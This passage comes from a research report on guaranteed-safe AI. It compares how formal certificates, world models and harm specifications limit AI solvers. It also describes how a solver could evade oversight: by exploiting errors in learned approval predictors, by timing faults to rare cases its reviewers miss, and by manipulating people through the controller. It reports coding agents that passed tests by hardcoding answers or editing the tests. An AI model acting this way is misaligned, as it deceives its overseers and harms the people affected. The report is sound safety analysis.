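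Engineers could give the solver only the current, approved files, but without the history it would repeat failed proofs. A better arrangement might be to store failed proofs separately from human comments and show the solver the proofs but not the comments. The checker's replies are safe to show the solver, because the counterexamples and informative error messages it returns in the 2024 thesis depend only on the mathematics.

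Dalrymple's thesis is much clearer about checking the solver's output than about limiting its input. It sets no rule about what else the solver's prompt may contain, so it is looser than his 2022 plan, which limited the optimiser to the formal world model.

### The objective

A solver that is rewarded when a checker accepts its certificate has an objective that does not refer to people. The checker's result does not depend on who is watching, so the solver cannot increase its reward by predicting anyone's reaction.

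This also makes some bugs less dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that developers build a system for a limited task, but a mistake leads it to pursue some objective without limit. They think it would be better for that objective to be abstract, like solving puzzles, than closely connected to human preferences. In their toy example, an error reverses the sign of the objective. A solver that seeks valid proofs would then produce invalid ones, which the checker would reject, but a system that maximises a measure of people's welfare would look for ways to make them miserable.

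An objective's specification can still include information about people. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which some terms are neural networks trained to recognise human concepts. For example, residents might rate several thousand past power cuts, and engineers might train a network on those ratings to identify severe cuts. The specification could then require the chance of a severe cut to stay below 1% a year.

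The solver now has to find a controller whose power cuts the network does not classify as severe. Even if its own weights contain nothing about people, the solver is searching directly against the network, a predictor of approval, which is the in-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant regard as most dangerous. Suppose the network wrongly passes 1 severe pattern in 1,000. A solver that examines a million severe patterns will find about 1,000 that pass. The certificate would be valid, because it proves a claim about the network's classifications, but residents would still lose their heating.

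Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the general problem that a proxy for harm may match people's judgements well in normal conditions but stop matching them once a system optimises for it, so they want specifications to be highly accurate when the system is strong. Their rule that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely helps somewhat, because the solver can stop searching once it meets the 1% limit. But if exploiting the network's mistakes is the easiest way to meet the limit, the solver will probably do that.

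The same problem can arise outside the safety specification. Dalrymple also wants formal criteria for success at the task and controllers that perform well in typical conditions. If a grid company measured success by the number of complaints, a controller could improve its score by moving power cuts to neighbourhoods where people rarely complain.

### Rejection by people

People would also see some of the solver's results after the checker accepted them. The thesis includes plans for software to review proven guarantees and sample runs, attack the results, and write new specifications when the old ones fall short. The process would therefore be subject to the outer-loop optimisation that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, in which repeatedly rejecting designs favours those whose faults the reviewers miss.

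The amount of information that rejection passes on has a limit. Suppose the reviewers see up to N designs, return each unsatisfactory one without comment, and stop at the first they accept. The result they keep depends on their judgement only through the number of the round in which they stopped. That number carries at most log₂ N bits, so

I(O; H) ≤ I(W, X; H) + log₂ N.

Learning which of 11 designs reviewers chose gives a solver at most 3.5 bits of information about them, and with 1,000 designs the limit is about 10 bits. A frontier model's weights must contain far more information about how people judge. The limit no longer holds if reviewers give reasons, because a page of comments can carry thousands of bits. Even a few bits can have a large effect. If reviewers never look at what happens after midnight, a solver that learns this can put every fault after midnight.

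How much a solver learns about its reviewers therefore depends on what engineers do with rejections. When Dantzig's program returned a diet with 200 bouillon cubes, he added a limit of three. That constraint contained a fact about food and very little about Dantzig's habits as a reviewer. Engineers who turn each rejection into a formal constraint likewise add little about the reviewers. If they instead train the solver on the rejections, its weights start to fit the reviewers.

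*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* explains that, for a hard problem, AlphaProof trains briefly and intensively on that problem and variants of it. The checker marks every attempt, so this training makes the system better at the mathematics. If the marks came from a review panel, or from a network trained to predict the panel's verdicts, the same method would make the system better at satisfying the panel.

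### Certificates in place of persuasion

The transit designs in Kumar and Garrabrant's example come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence, and people have to decide whether to believe them. A certificate removes that step, because persuasive writing has no effect on the checker's result. In 2022, davidad set out the requirement that AI could speed up or slow down the checking but could not affect whether the answer was correct. He also argued that checking a system against a model could rule out bad behaviour whatever its cause, whether the system was deceiving its developers or had learned the wrong goal, but only relative to the formal specification.

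At this step, a solver with a perfect model of its reviewers has no advantage over a solver with no such model. This is guaranteed-safe AI's strongest reply to the audit argument, and it does not require removing knowledge from the solver.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, whose kernel verifies each one, and the *Lectures* conclude that this completely eliminates hallucinations. That is fair for the proofs, but a machine can still produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

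Developers have caught AI coding agents passing tests without doing the task, either by writing special cases for the inputs that the tests use or by changing the tests themselves. Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted proof kernel is much harder to cheat in this way, because the system has to prove that its code is correct in all cases. A sorting program could pass 20 tests by storing the 20 answers, but that program could not be proved to sort every possible list.

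A proof is only as demanding as its specification, however. If the specification says only that the output must be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The formal language can also set traps. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a drafter records the grid's frequency as a whole number of millihertz, f, and requires that

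(f − 50,000)² ≤ 250,000,

which looks like a rule that keeps the frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50. At 48 hertz, f is 48,000. The difference should be −2,000, but with natural numbers it comes out as 0, and the frequency passes. Nothing in the rule prevents it from falling all the way to zero.

A solver can find this gap without knowing anything about people. Such a solver would have no reason to hide the gap, and might well deliver a controller that let the frequency collapse in the first sample run. Reviewers would notice, as Anne Dantzig noticed the vinegar. A solver that could predict the reviewers, and had some reason to mislead them, could limit its use of the gap to rare nights when the frequency falls to 49.4 hertz. The certificate would be equally valid in both cases, so the difference would appear only when people inspected the results.

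A proof also covers only what the world model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Some memory chips, for example, flip a stored bit when a program repeatedly reads the neighbouring row. But verified software can hold up well in practice. Ammann cites a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

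The certificate leaves other paths from the solver to people, and engineers have to close each of them separately:

- Proof files usually allow comments in ordinary language. A program can strip these out before anyone opens the file.
- If the solver picks the sample runs that reviewers see, it can pick flattering ones. Engineers could draw them with random numbers from a public source, as the thesis already proposes for certificates based on random calculations.
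- The controller itself may communicate with the public. One that pays owners of electric cars to delay charging sends them prices and perhaps messages. If engineers made it by compressing a frontier model, some of that model's knowledge of people may survive, and the controller would have a way to use it.

### What each solver answers

The audit argument can hold where the manipulation argument fails, because a certificate can make an audit more independent without making the solver any less able to manipulate people.

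| Solver | Audit argument | Manipulation argument |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with formal channels only | The certificate answers it for the policy. People still have to audit the specification. | The knowledge is present, and safety depends on the channels staying closed. |
| Solver trained only on mathematics and computer science, connected only to a theorem prover | The certificate answers it for the policy, and a sample run that looks good is also better evidence. | Mostly answered, if developers filter the literature and avoid general models. |
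| Either solver, with a learned predictor of approval in the specification | Not answered, because the certificate covers only the predictor's verdicts. | The solver can exploit the predictor's mistakes even without knowledge of its own. |
| One frontier model that drafts the specification and also proves that the policy meets it | Answered for the proof only. The reviewers are judging a specification from a model that can predict them. | The knowledge is present, and the model talks to its reviewers. |

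Restricting a frontier model to formal channels gives poor protection against the small mistakes that the manipulation argument is about. If an engineer forgets to strip the comments from proof files, or connects the solver to a chat tool to help with debugging, the model gains a route to people and already has the knowledge to use it. A solver trained only on mathematics would have almost no such knowledge if the same mistake were made. It would have to learn about people first, which might give the engineers time to notice. How much time depends on the solver's ability, and Shah worried that a very capable system would learn quickly.

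Restricting the frontier model's channels also wastes some of what it has learned. Given Dantzig's diet problem, it could avoid proposing 200 bouillon cubes a day, but it could not report that the specification lacked a limit on salt, because its only outputs are a policy and a certificate. If engineers let it suggest missing limits, it would be a drafting model as well as a solver, and people would have to judge its suggestions without a checker.

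## People inside the formal world model

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the world model will often have to describe people, so one human model reaches the solver however developers train it. They doubt that anyone can describe human behaviour in a way that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, because a program that predicted people that well would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose using nondeterminism, as the toy grid did for its disturbances, so that the verifier has to check the specification against everything a person might do.

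### The levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by safety on six levels.

- **Level 0:** there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data.
- **Level 1:** a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- **Level 2:** a machine-learned system that generates causal models. Researchers test whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed, for example in scientific papers.
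- **Level 3:** causal models that AI may help to write but human experts audit in full.
- **Level 4:** models that engineers have formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** there is no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

Nobody can derive a pedestrian's next step from physics, so level 3 is probably the highest that a detailed model of people can reach. A list of possible behaviours suits that level because experts can read it and argue about what is missing. If the list includes everything a human body can do, the part of the world model that covers people comes close to level 5.

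The paper's example of a self-driving car, whose world model includes people and their preferences, relies less on nondeterminism than this remedy suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the models in this example to be stochastic, with some parts learned from data and others written by experts.

### A car and a pedestrian

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) is 8 metres from a pedestrian at the kerb. Its computer takes 0.5 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At speed v, the car needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop, which is 15 metres at 10 m/s.

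If the world model allows a pedestrian to step out at any time, and the specification requires that the car never hit her, the car has to be able to stop within 8 metres. Solving 0.5v + v²/10 = 8 gives a speed of about 6.8 m/s. The car must already have slowed to that speed, even if she is facing the other way and talking to a friend.

Now suppose the world model gives a probability of 0.00001 that she steps out when the car is too close to stop, and the specification permits a risk of 0.0001 for each pedestrian the car passes. The car may keep going at 10 m/s. In a million such passes, the specification would allow 100 collisions. About 10 people would step out, and the car would hit each of them at about 8.4 m/s, because it would have only 3 metres to brake.

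The nondeterministic version is stricter than it seems from the 6.8 m/s figure. The car must have slowed to 4.3 m/s at 4 metres from the pedestrian and to 1.5 m/s at 1 metre, so it stops beside her and can never pass. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

To let the car pass, engineers have to shrink the set of things the pedestrian might do. Suppose she stands 3 metres from the car's path and the set limits her to 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, so she needs 2 seconds to reach the path. A car 4.5 metres long can then safely keep going at 10 m/s. If she sets off when the car is more than 15 metres away, it can stop. If it is closer, it will pass completely in less than 2 seconds. But a child running at 3 m/s needs only 1 second to reach the path, and the proof does not cover that child. The 1.5 m/s limit is a prediction about people, like the toy grid's limit of 0.05 hertz.

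### Four ways to represent a person

World models can represent the pedestrian in at least four ways, and each makes the guarantee depend on a different assumption.

| Representation | The pedestrian | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Set of allowed behaviours | She may step out at any moment, but no faster than 1.5 m/s | Nobody does anything outside the set |
| Fixed probabilities | She steps out in 1 of every 100,000 passes | The number is right and stays right |
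| Noisily rational agent | She is heading for the shop opposite and usually takes the shortest way | The model includes her real goal, and her departures from the shortest way follow the assumed pattern |
| Learned predictor | A network trained on recordings of pedestrians gives a range of likely paths | The recordings cover the situation, including rare events, and the network has learned them correctly |

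### Sets of allowed behaviours

The best-known set-based approach in driving is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed for the driving-technology company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They rejected statistical testing because it would require too much driving. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so engineers would need to drive a self-driving car around 30 billion miles to show that it was a thousand times safer, and start again whenever they changed its planning software.

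RSS instead assumes the worst behaviour within fixed limits. Take two cars in one lane, with the follower at speed v and the leader at speed w. During the follower's reaction time ρ, the leader may brake as hard as b_max while the follower accelerates at up to a. The follower then brakes at b_min or harder. The cars cannot collide if the gap between them is at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − w²/(2b_max).

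If both drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 (the last three in m/s²), the gap has to be about 29 metres. If the leader can really brake at 10 m/s², the gap has to be about 34 metres, and a proof that assumes a maximum of 8 m/s² no longer guarantees safety.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the collision rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for machines that combine computer control with continuous motion. At each step of their model, both drivers pick any acceleration within the limits, and the proof covers every sequence of choices. They also proved that if the cars start any closer than the required gap, some choices within the limits end in a collision. Both results also hold for cars driving towards each other in one lane, though there the proof requires both drivers to brake.

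Strauss and Mitsch then derived a monitor from the formal model and tested it in simulation on a following car with a faulty controller. The monitor raised the alarm when the car should have started braking, early enough to prevent the collision. The proofs cover only movement along a lane, and no real drivers took part.

These proofs are manageable partly because they leave out psychology. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that RSS treats each vehicle as a black box that must follow a contract. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to intersections and notes that the contract also sets rules for other road users, such as pedestrians.

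A contract describes what people ought to do, which may differ from what they might do. Engineers could write one that forbids pedestrians from stepping out when a car is within 15 metres, and the car could then pass at 10 m/s. If a pedestrian steps out anyway, the proof shows only that the car was not to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can avoid every accident, and aim for one that never causes an accident and can compensate for other people's "reasonable" mistakes. They want regulators to help set the parameters. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because it depends on what a society accepts. In this report's terms, such a contract contains a representation of preferences as well as a predictor of behaviour.

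Sets of possible behaviours also suit people who operate machines. In *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, Bolton and Bass (2010) verified the use of a programmable device with separate models of the operator's mission, the operator's task behaviour, the interface, the automation and the surroundings. Because the models are separate, engineers can add a mistake to the operator's possible behaviours without rewriting the model of the device.

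### Fixed probabilities

A world model with fixed probabilities is usually a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) starts from a psychological model of a driver, who steers by a near point and a far point on the road and tracks the time gap to the car ahead. It groups the driver's possible states into a finite set, which gives a Markov chain that PRISM, a standard verification tool, can check. Finer groupings describe the driver better, but the number of states grows exponentially and the check soon becomes impossible, so the model has to be compressed.

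The probabilities can also come directly from observation. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a user study whose data went into a Markov chain of how much automation drivers prefer as a journey goes on. The chain's predictions depend only on its current state, so they are the same for a driver whose car has just frightened him and a relaxed driver, unless the designers include fear among the states.

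Probabilities estimated from data have a margin of error, so the world model may need a range for each one, as with the evening surge on the grid. *Learning-Based Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2020) uses such a range for a cruise controller that follows a human driver, and the range narrows as the car collects data.

Suppose engineers have watched the car pass pedestrians 10,000 times and nobody has stepped out. With 95% confidence, the probability of someone stepping out could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. That is above the permitted 1 in 10,000, so the car would have to slow down. The engineers would need about 30,000 passes in which nobody stepped out before the car could keep its speed. This assumes that people's habits stay the same while the engineers count.

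### Noisily rational people

A third method starts from a person's goal. It gives each action u a value Q(u), which measures how well the action serves that goal, and assumes that she chooses u with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(u)). When β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best action.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, treat β as a measure of how reliable the robot's model of a person is, instead of how rational she is. Suppose she can walk 10 metres straight to a door or take an 11-metre detour, so that Q is −10 or −11. The model gives the detour a probability of about 1 in 22,000 if β is 10, and about 49% if β is 0.05. If the robot starts with equal probability on both values and then sees her take the detour, the probability that β is 10 drops to about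 1 in 11,000. The robot then widens its predictions and keeps further away from her.

To test this, Fisac and colleagues used cameras to track 16 people walking a total of 48 routes in three settings. They then simulated a small drone flying among the recorded walkers, with a 1% limit on the estimated probability of collision. They compared the drone that adjusted β with drones that kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10.

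- When people walked straight to a goal the drone had in its model, all three drones did about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from its model, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its destination sooner than the others.
- When people headed for a goal missing from its model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone arrived several seconds earlier.

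The 1% limit does not cap the risk of a whole flight at 1%, because the planner estimates that risk by the highest risk at any single moment. If the risk were 1% at each of ten independent moments, the total would be almost 10%, but the planner would still estimate it as 1%. People move continuously, so the moments are not independent and the error is smaller than in this example. Fisac and colleagues still concede that the planner tends to underestimate the risk, and rely on the drone to keep replanning as it gets new observations. The estimate is not yet a sound upper bound by the standards of guaranteed-safe AI. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the method's predictions with hardware acceleration.

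The simulated walkers also could not react to the drone, because their movements were replayed from recordings. The model likewise assumes that real people do not react to the drone.

### Learned predictors

The most serious evidence against probabilistic models of people comes from Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*. They used drone recordings of traffic on German motorways to measure how often a driver's path fell outside the region where a model predicted it would stay with a given probability.

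The test was designed to be easy. It used only situations that closely matched ones in the training data, and the models were told which lane each driver was heading for. Models based on the bell curve, which most neural-network predictors also use, may be good enough for events as common as 1 in 100. For rarer events they were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and combining up to four bell curves did not help. The noisily rational model reduces to a bell curve in this setting, so it fails in the same way.

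Cheng and colleagues also tried learning the boundary directly from the data, without assuming its shape. The amount of data needed rises in proportion to the event's rarity. They think safety-critical systems need a failure probability of about 1 in 100 million for every ten seconds of driving, and they project that this would take trillions of kilometres of data. All the cars and lorries in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

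Setting a very low risk level does not solve the problem either. The region that a bell curve predicts a car will leave only about once in 10 million times extended into the lanes on both sides, so other cars could hardly drive alongside. At very low levels of risk, a probabilistic model can therefore be just as restrictive as a large set of possible behaviours, while being less reliable.

### People who learn how the car behaves

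Self-driving cars can change the behaviour of the people around them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive once they are used to the cars, which would undermine the cars' earlier safety record.

If pedestrians learn that the car always brakes for anyone in the road, some will stop checking whether it has room to stop. If the share who step out too late rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a car at 10 m/s runs ten times the permitted risk. Its certificate still passes the checker, because the world model has the old probability. Updating it would force the car to slow to 6.8 m/s at 8 metres, which would make stepping out safer and probably more common.

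The car with the nondeterministic model was already driving that slowly, and its guarantee survives because the model always allowed for pedestrians stepping out. But pedestrians can now hold the car up whenever they like, and it may take a very long time to cross a town centre. Nondeterminism protects the safety guarantee when people adapt, but not the car's usefulness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to avoid overly defensive driving because it would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

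They also explain why testing a model of people under one driving policy is little evidence of its accuracy under the next. A simulator might predict a car's accident rate almost perfectly until engineers install a new policy that, once in 100 million times, does something strange that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may never have had to model that confusion, so its record doesn't show that it can predict the new policy's accident rate. This is a particular problem for guaranteed-safe AI, because the solver's job is to find new policies, while the data about people always come from their encounters with older ones.

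### How errors add up

A small chance of error at each step in a model of a person can become a much larger one over a journey. The grid's bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance that the world model is wrong at any one step, applies here too. A car that predicts pedestrians ten times a second goes through 36,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a million, the chance of at least one model failure can reach 3.5% an hour. To bring that down to the one in a billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want for fatal accidents, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion.

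This bound cannot be improved in general. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) shows that if two models' next-step probabilities differ by at most ε in matching states, the probability of any event within k steps can differ between them by up to 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For every ε and k, some pair of models reaches that maximum. For questions with no time limit, such as whether the car ever hits anyone, *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) shows that the difference can equal ε times the expected number of steps. If a trip lasts 10,000 steps on average and ε is one in a million, the calculated probability of a collision can therefore be off by one percentage point.

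Engineers often compensate for unreliable parts by using several at once. If two independent sensors each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 times, both will miss her once in a million. Cheng and colleagues think independence may be a fair assumption for sensors but not for predictions of behaviour. Two predictors trained on similar recordings are likely to mispredict the same person.

Shorter guarantees help somewhat. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless engineers can verify it again. A ten-minute guarantee covers 6,000 steps, and with the same ε the model's chance of failure is at most 0.6%. Over many renewals the risk builds up again, unless the engineers use each renewal to check the model and correct it, for instance if pedestrians' habits have changed.

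### Searching against a modelled person

When a world model contains people, the solver searches for policies that work well against a human model. What the solver can exploit depends on whether the modelled people respond to the controller.

Suppose the data show that 1 in 5,000 pedestrians step out too late in front of a car that approaches at a steady 10 m/s, but only 1 in 100,000 do so if the car speeds up as it approaches. The specification permits 1 in 10,000, so a steady approach fails, but slowing down or speeding up passes. If the car also has to finish its journey quickly, the solver will return a plan that speeds up, and the certificate will be valid even though the plan meets the limit by frightening pedestrians into staying off the road.

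A solver trained only on mathematics would find this plan as easily as a frontier model would, because its files represent fear only as a probability that falls as the car's acceleration rises. Similarly, if a world model of the electricity grid specifies that households use 5% less power after a blackout warning, a solver could keep the frequency steady by sending warnings when there is no danger of a blackout.

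Plans of this kind become available when the modelled person's behaviour depends on what the controller does, the change in her behaviour helps meet the specification or improve performance, and no constraint rules out the means of changing it. Some designers want the first two conditions to hold. For example, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on planning for autonomous cars that "leverage effects on human actions".

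A purely nondeterministic model blocks these plans within the guarantee. If the pedestrian may step out whatever the car does, frightening her gains nothing, because the proof must still cover the case where she steps out. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism because it keeps the world model understandable, but this protection may be just as valuable. Engineers lose it if they make the set of possible behaviours depend on what the car does, for example by assuming that nobody steps in front of an accelerating car. They can also lose it outside the guarantee, when they ask for good performance in typical conditions, because describing those conditions requires probabilities. The solver can then look for plans that improve those probabilities by influencing people.

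When the model assumes that people never react, as in the drone experiment, the solver also has no basis for choosing a route for its influence on them. The real drone may still affect people.

Learned predictors are the riskiest human models. The solver can influence real people, and it can also find unusual manoeuvres for which the network wrongly predicts that everyone will stay on the pavement. It can exploit errors in a learned predictor of approval in the specification in the same way.

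### Constraints on influence

Engineers who need a model in which people react can add constraints to the specification. One option is to require that the guarantee also hold when people behave as they would around an ordinary car. A plan that relies on frightening pedestrians then fails, because 1 in 5,000 would step out and the car could not stop. But this check would also reject a grid controller that pays the owners of electric cars to delay charging, because that plan works only if they respond.

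Dalrymple and colleagues mention a much stricter condition, under which the AI has no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Such conditions are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. A grid controller has to influence the outside world to do its job, so it would need a version of the condition that covers people but not power stations.

Cheng and colleagues propose contracts in which each road user must not mislead others about its intentions, assuming the others do not mislead it. A car could not pretend to yield to a merging vehicle and then speed up to hit it. A general ban on misleading people would need a model of what they believe, which is another human model. A narrower rule that refers only to positions and speeds avoids this. For example, once the car has started to slow for a pedestrian, it may not speed up until she is out of its path. The frightening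 plan would satisfy that rule, because the car never starts to slow and never hides what it is doing. Ruling out the plan would need another constraint, such as a ban on accelerating towards anyone within 20 metres.

For the grid, the specification could list the permitted means of influence. It might allow published prices below a fixed cap and forbid all other messages to households. This would stop the false warnings, but the solver could still search for the pattern of prices that makes the most use of people's habits, such as a high price at an hour when many owners forget to check. The people who write the specification would have to decide whether that is a fair use of prices or takes advantage of people.

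## Defining harm without modelling what people want

Deciding whether a pattern of prices takes advantage of people requires knowing what they value and how they think. Setting a limit on blackouts requires much less of this knowledge, because almost everyone wants to avoid them. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on the hope that most safety requirements are like the blackout limit, so that a specification can rule out disasters without representing everything people want.

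### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

In his 2022 plan, Dalrymple called this hope the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, where "deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions. The hypothesis is that there is a set of features, each of which people can understand, for scoring any course of events in the world model over a limited time. A feature scores 0 if nothing goes wrong in the respect it measures, and below 0 if something does. The set has to meet two conditions:

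- If every feature scores close to 0, humanity will very probably survive.
- Technology within the reach of science can very probably keep every feature at 0.

Dalrymple draws an analogy with concerts, where someone who knows nothing about music can still protect the audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. A feature for this might assign 0 to a concert that never exceeds 80 decibels and −5 to one that peaks at 85, whether or not the audience likes the music.

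A fully aligned AI would act on everything humanity would endorse if people knew more and thought for longer, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Dalrymple wanted a property Q that follows from full alignment and is still strong enough to imply that the AI does not kill everyone. He saw a vast gap between full alignment and not killing everyone, and so plenty of room for a Q that someone could formalise. He thought it feasible to find features that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution appeared. Relying on them for decades would be riskier, because the AI would have great influence over the world in the meantime.

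The size of the gap is some reason to expect that Q exists, but less reason to expect that anyone can write it down. One online critic doubted that any finite list of rules would ensure humanity's survival. The hypothesis covers only survival. A power cut that kills ten people doesn't affect whether humanity survives, so the specification for a grid controller also needs a definition of harm to individuals.

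### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A specification that relies on a trained network to recognise severe power cuts is at level 4 of their scale. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, shows what each specification would have to represent about people.

| Level | Specification | What it represents about people |
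|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by their intuitions and preferences | Nothing formal, because the judges are people |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Whatever the AI learned about people in training |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Often only a limit that somebody chose |
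| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | A learned prediction of how people would classify events |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit in full | Whatever the AI proposed and the auditors accepted |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety, which take great effort to formalise | What counts as harm to a person |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | All human preferences |

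The amount of human modelling doesn't rise steadily with the level. A hand-written rule at level 3 can contain less about people than the ordinary-language rules below it, and the biggest jump is from level 6 to level 7. Deontic sufficiency amounts to the claim that level 6 is enough.

For a narrow application, level 3 may be enough. The 2024 paper suggests that a specification for automated medical research could limit the danger of the proposed molecules, and that one for a self-driving car could forbid collisions. Nobody can formally define what it means for the car's cameras to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define a collision, so they can write a specification for the whole car even if they cannot write one for each part.

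Proving that a general assistant never gives harmful advice is much harder. The verifier would need a detailed world model, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about whoever follows it. Requiring only that the assistant never give advice it believes to be harmful would mean extracting its beliefs, which nobody can do reliably for a black-box model. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

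### New harms and total harm

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), which Dalrymple wrote, gives an example of a specification that limits harm. In simplified notation, it is

P( some person v has Harmed(v) under AIController and not Harmed(v) under DoNothing ) < 10⁻⁴.

For each way the unknowns could turn out, such as the weather, equipment failures and people's choices, the verifier in effect runs the world model twice, once with the AI in control and once with a controller that does nothing. It checks whether anyone comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. The probability of finding such a person, taken over all the unknowns, has to stay below 0.0001.

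Suppose the AI adjusts one patient's insulin pump, and doing nothing means leaving the pump on a fixed dose. Out of 10,000 equally likely ways her week could go, she comes to harm in 10 with the fixed dose and in 8 with the AI. But in 5 of those 8, she would have been fine on the fixed dose.

| | No harm with the fixed dose | Harm with the fixed dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with the AI | 5 | 3 | 8 |
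| No harm with the AI | 9,985 | 7 | 9,992 |
| Total | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |

The AI prevents 7 harms and causes 5 new ones. The probability of a new harm is 0.0005, five times the limit, so the AI fails the specification. A controller that never changed the dose would pass, but it would leave the patient at higher risk.

Such a rule makes sense when several people are involved, because without it a grid controller could prevent 7 injuries in one town by causing 5 in another. But the insulin pump affects only one person, and if she cares only about her overall risk, she would choose the AI. The formula doesn't include her preference, so the rule overrides it.

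The formula also requires the world model to predict more than how often harm occurs. A clinical trial could estimate the totals of 10 and 8 by giving some patients the fixed dose and others the AI. It could not find the 5 new harms, because no patient can be observed under both treatments in the same week. Totals of 10 and 8 are compatible with any number of new harms from 0 to 8, so the pass or fail depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened to the same patient under the fixed dose. If the AI's controller drives a car, the model has to predict whether a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it would also have done so in front of an ordinary car.

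The rule becomes stricter as a controller affects more people. If a controller serves a million people and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a new harm, the chance that at least one person is harmed is about 0.001, ten times the limit of 0.0001. But the formula does not depend on how many people are harmed at once. A controller with a 0.00005 chance of causing injury passes whether it would injure one person or a million.

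### What "do nothing" means

Doing nothing is easy to define for a chatbot, which can stay silent. For a grid controller, it might mean sending no orders to power stations. The frequency would then soon leave its permitted band, and much of the country would lose power. In any run where that happens, a controller that cuts off the same town every evening counts as causing no new harm, because the town would have lost power anyway. The specification would therefore permit almost anything short of a national blackout.

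The control system that engineers use now would be a better baseline for the grid. Dalrymple wanted the programme's applications to have an existing controller for comparison, though mainly of performance. With that baseline, cutting off the town every evening would count as a new harm. But a controller that halved the number of power cuts could still fail if some of the remaining cuts fell on different streets.

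The starting time of the comparison also matters. Suppose an AI has run a town's heating for ten years, and residents have scrapped their boilers. If the AI switches itself off in January, it passes a comparison that starts today, because switching off counts as doing nothing. It fails a comparison that starts before the AI was installed, when people still had boilers. Short guarantees with frequent renewal make the later starting time more natural, because each renewal can restart the comparison.

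In the later text of the thesis, Dalrymple also refers to a decision theory based on *regret*, the gap between an action's result and the best result any available action would have achieved. Suppose avoiding harm is worth 1 to the insulin patient and coming to harm is worth 0. The AI has a regret of 1 in the 5 cases where only it causes harm, and the fixed dose has a regret of 1 in the 7 cases where the AI would have prevented harm. The expected regret is 0.0005 for the AI and 0.0007 for the fixed dose, so a rule that minimised regret would choose the AI, and doing nothing would no longer be safe by definition.

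### What "harmed" must know about a person

The condition "Harmed" could cover a short list of physical facts or nearly everything about someone's life. Testing whether a person is alive takes only a few facts about the body. Testing for "Injured", the condition that Dalrymple mentions in the later text, takes more of these facts but still no preferences. Testing whether a family has gone without heating for too long also requires knowing whether the household includes a baby or someone on dialysis. To determine whether losing a job, a friend or a reputation has made someone worse off, the system has to represent what that person cares about.

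Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest defining harm by how "a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome". This definition would cover subtle harms, but the specification would then include a predictor of human approval, and a solver could exploit that predictor's mistakes.

Even a definition of harm as basic as "nobody dies" simplifies only the model of what people want. The part of the world model that predicts their behaviour stays as complicated as before.

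### A causal definition of harm

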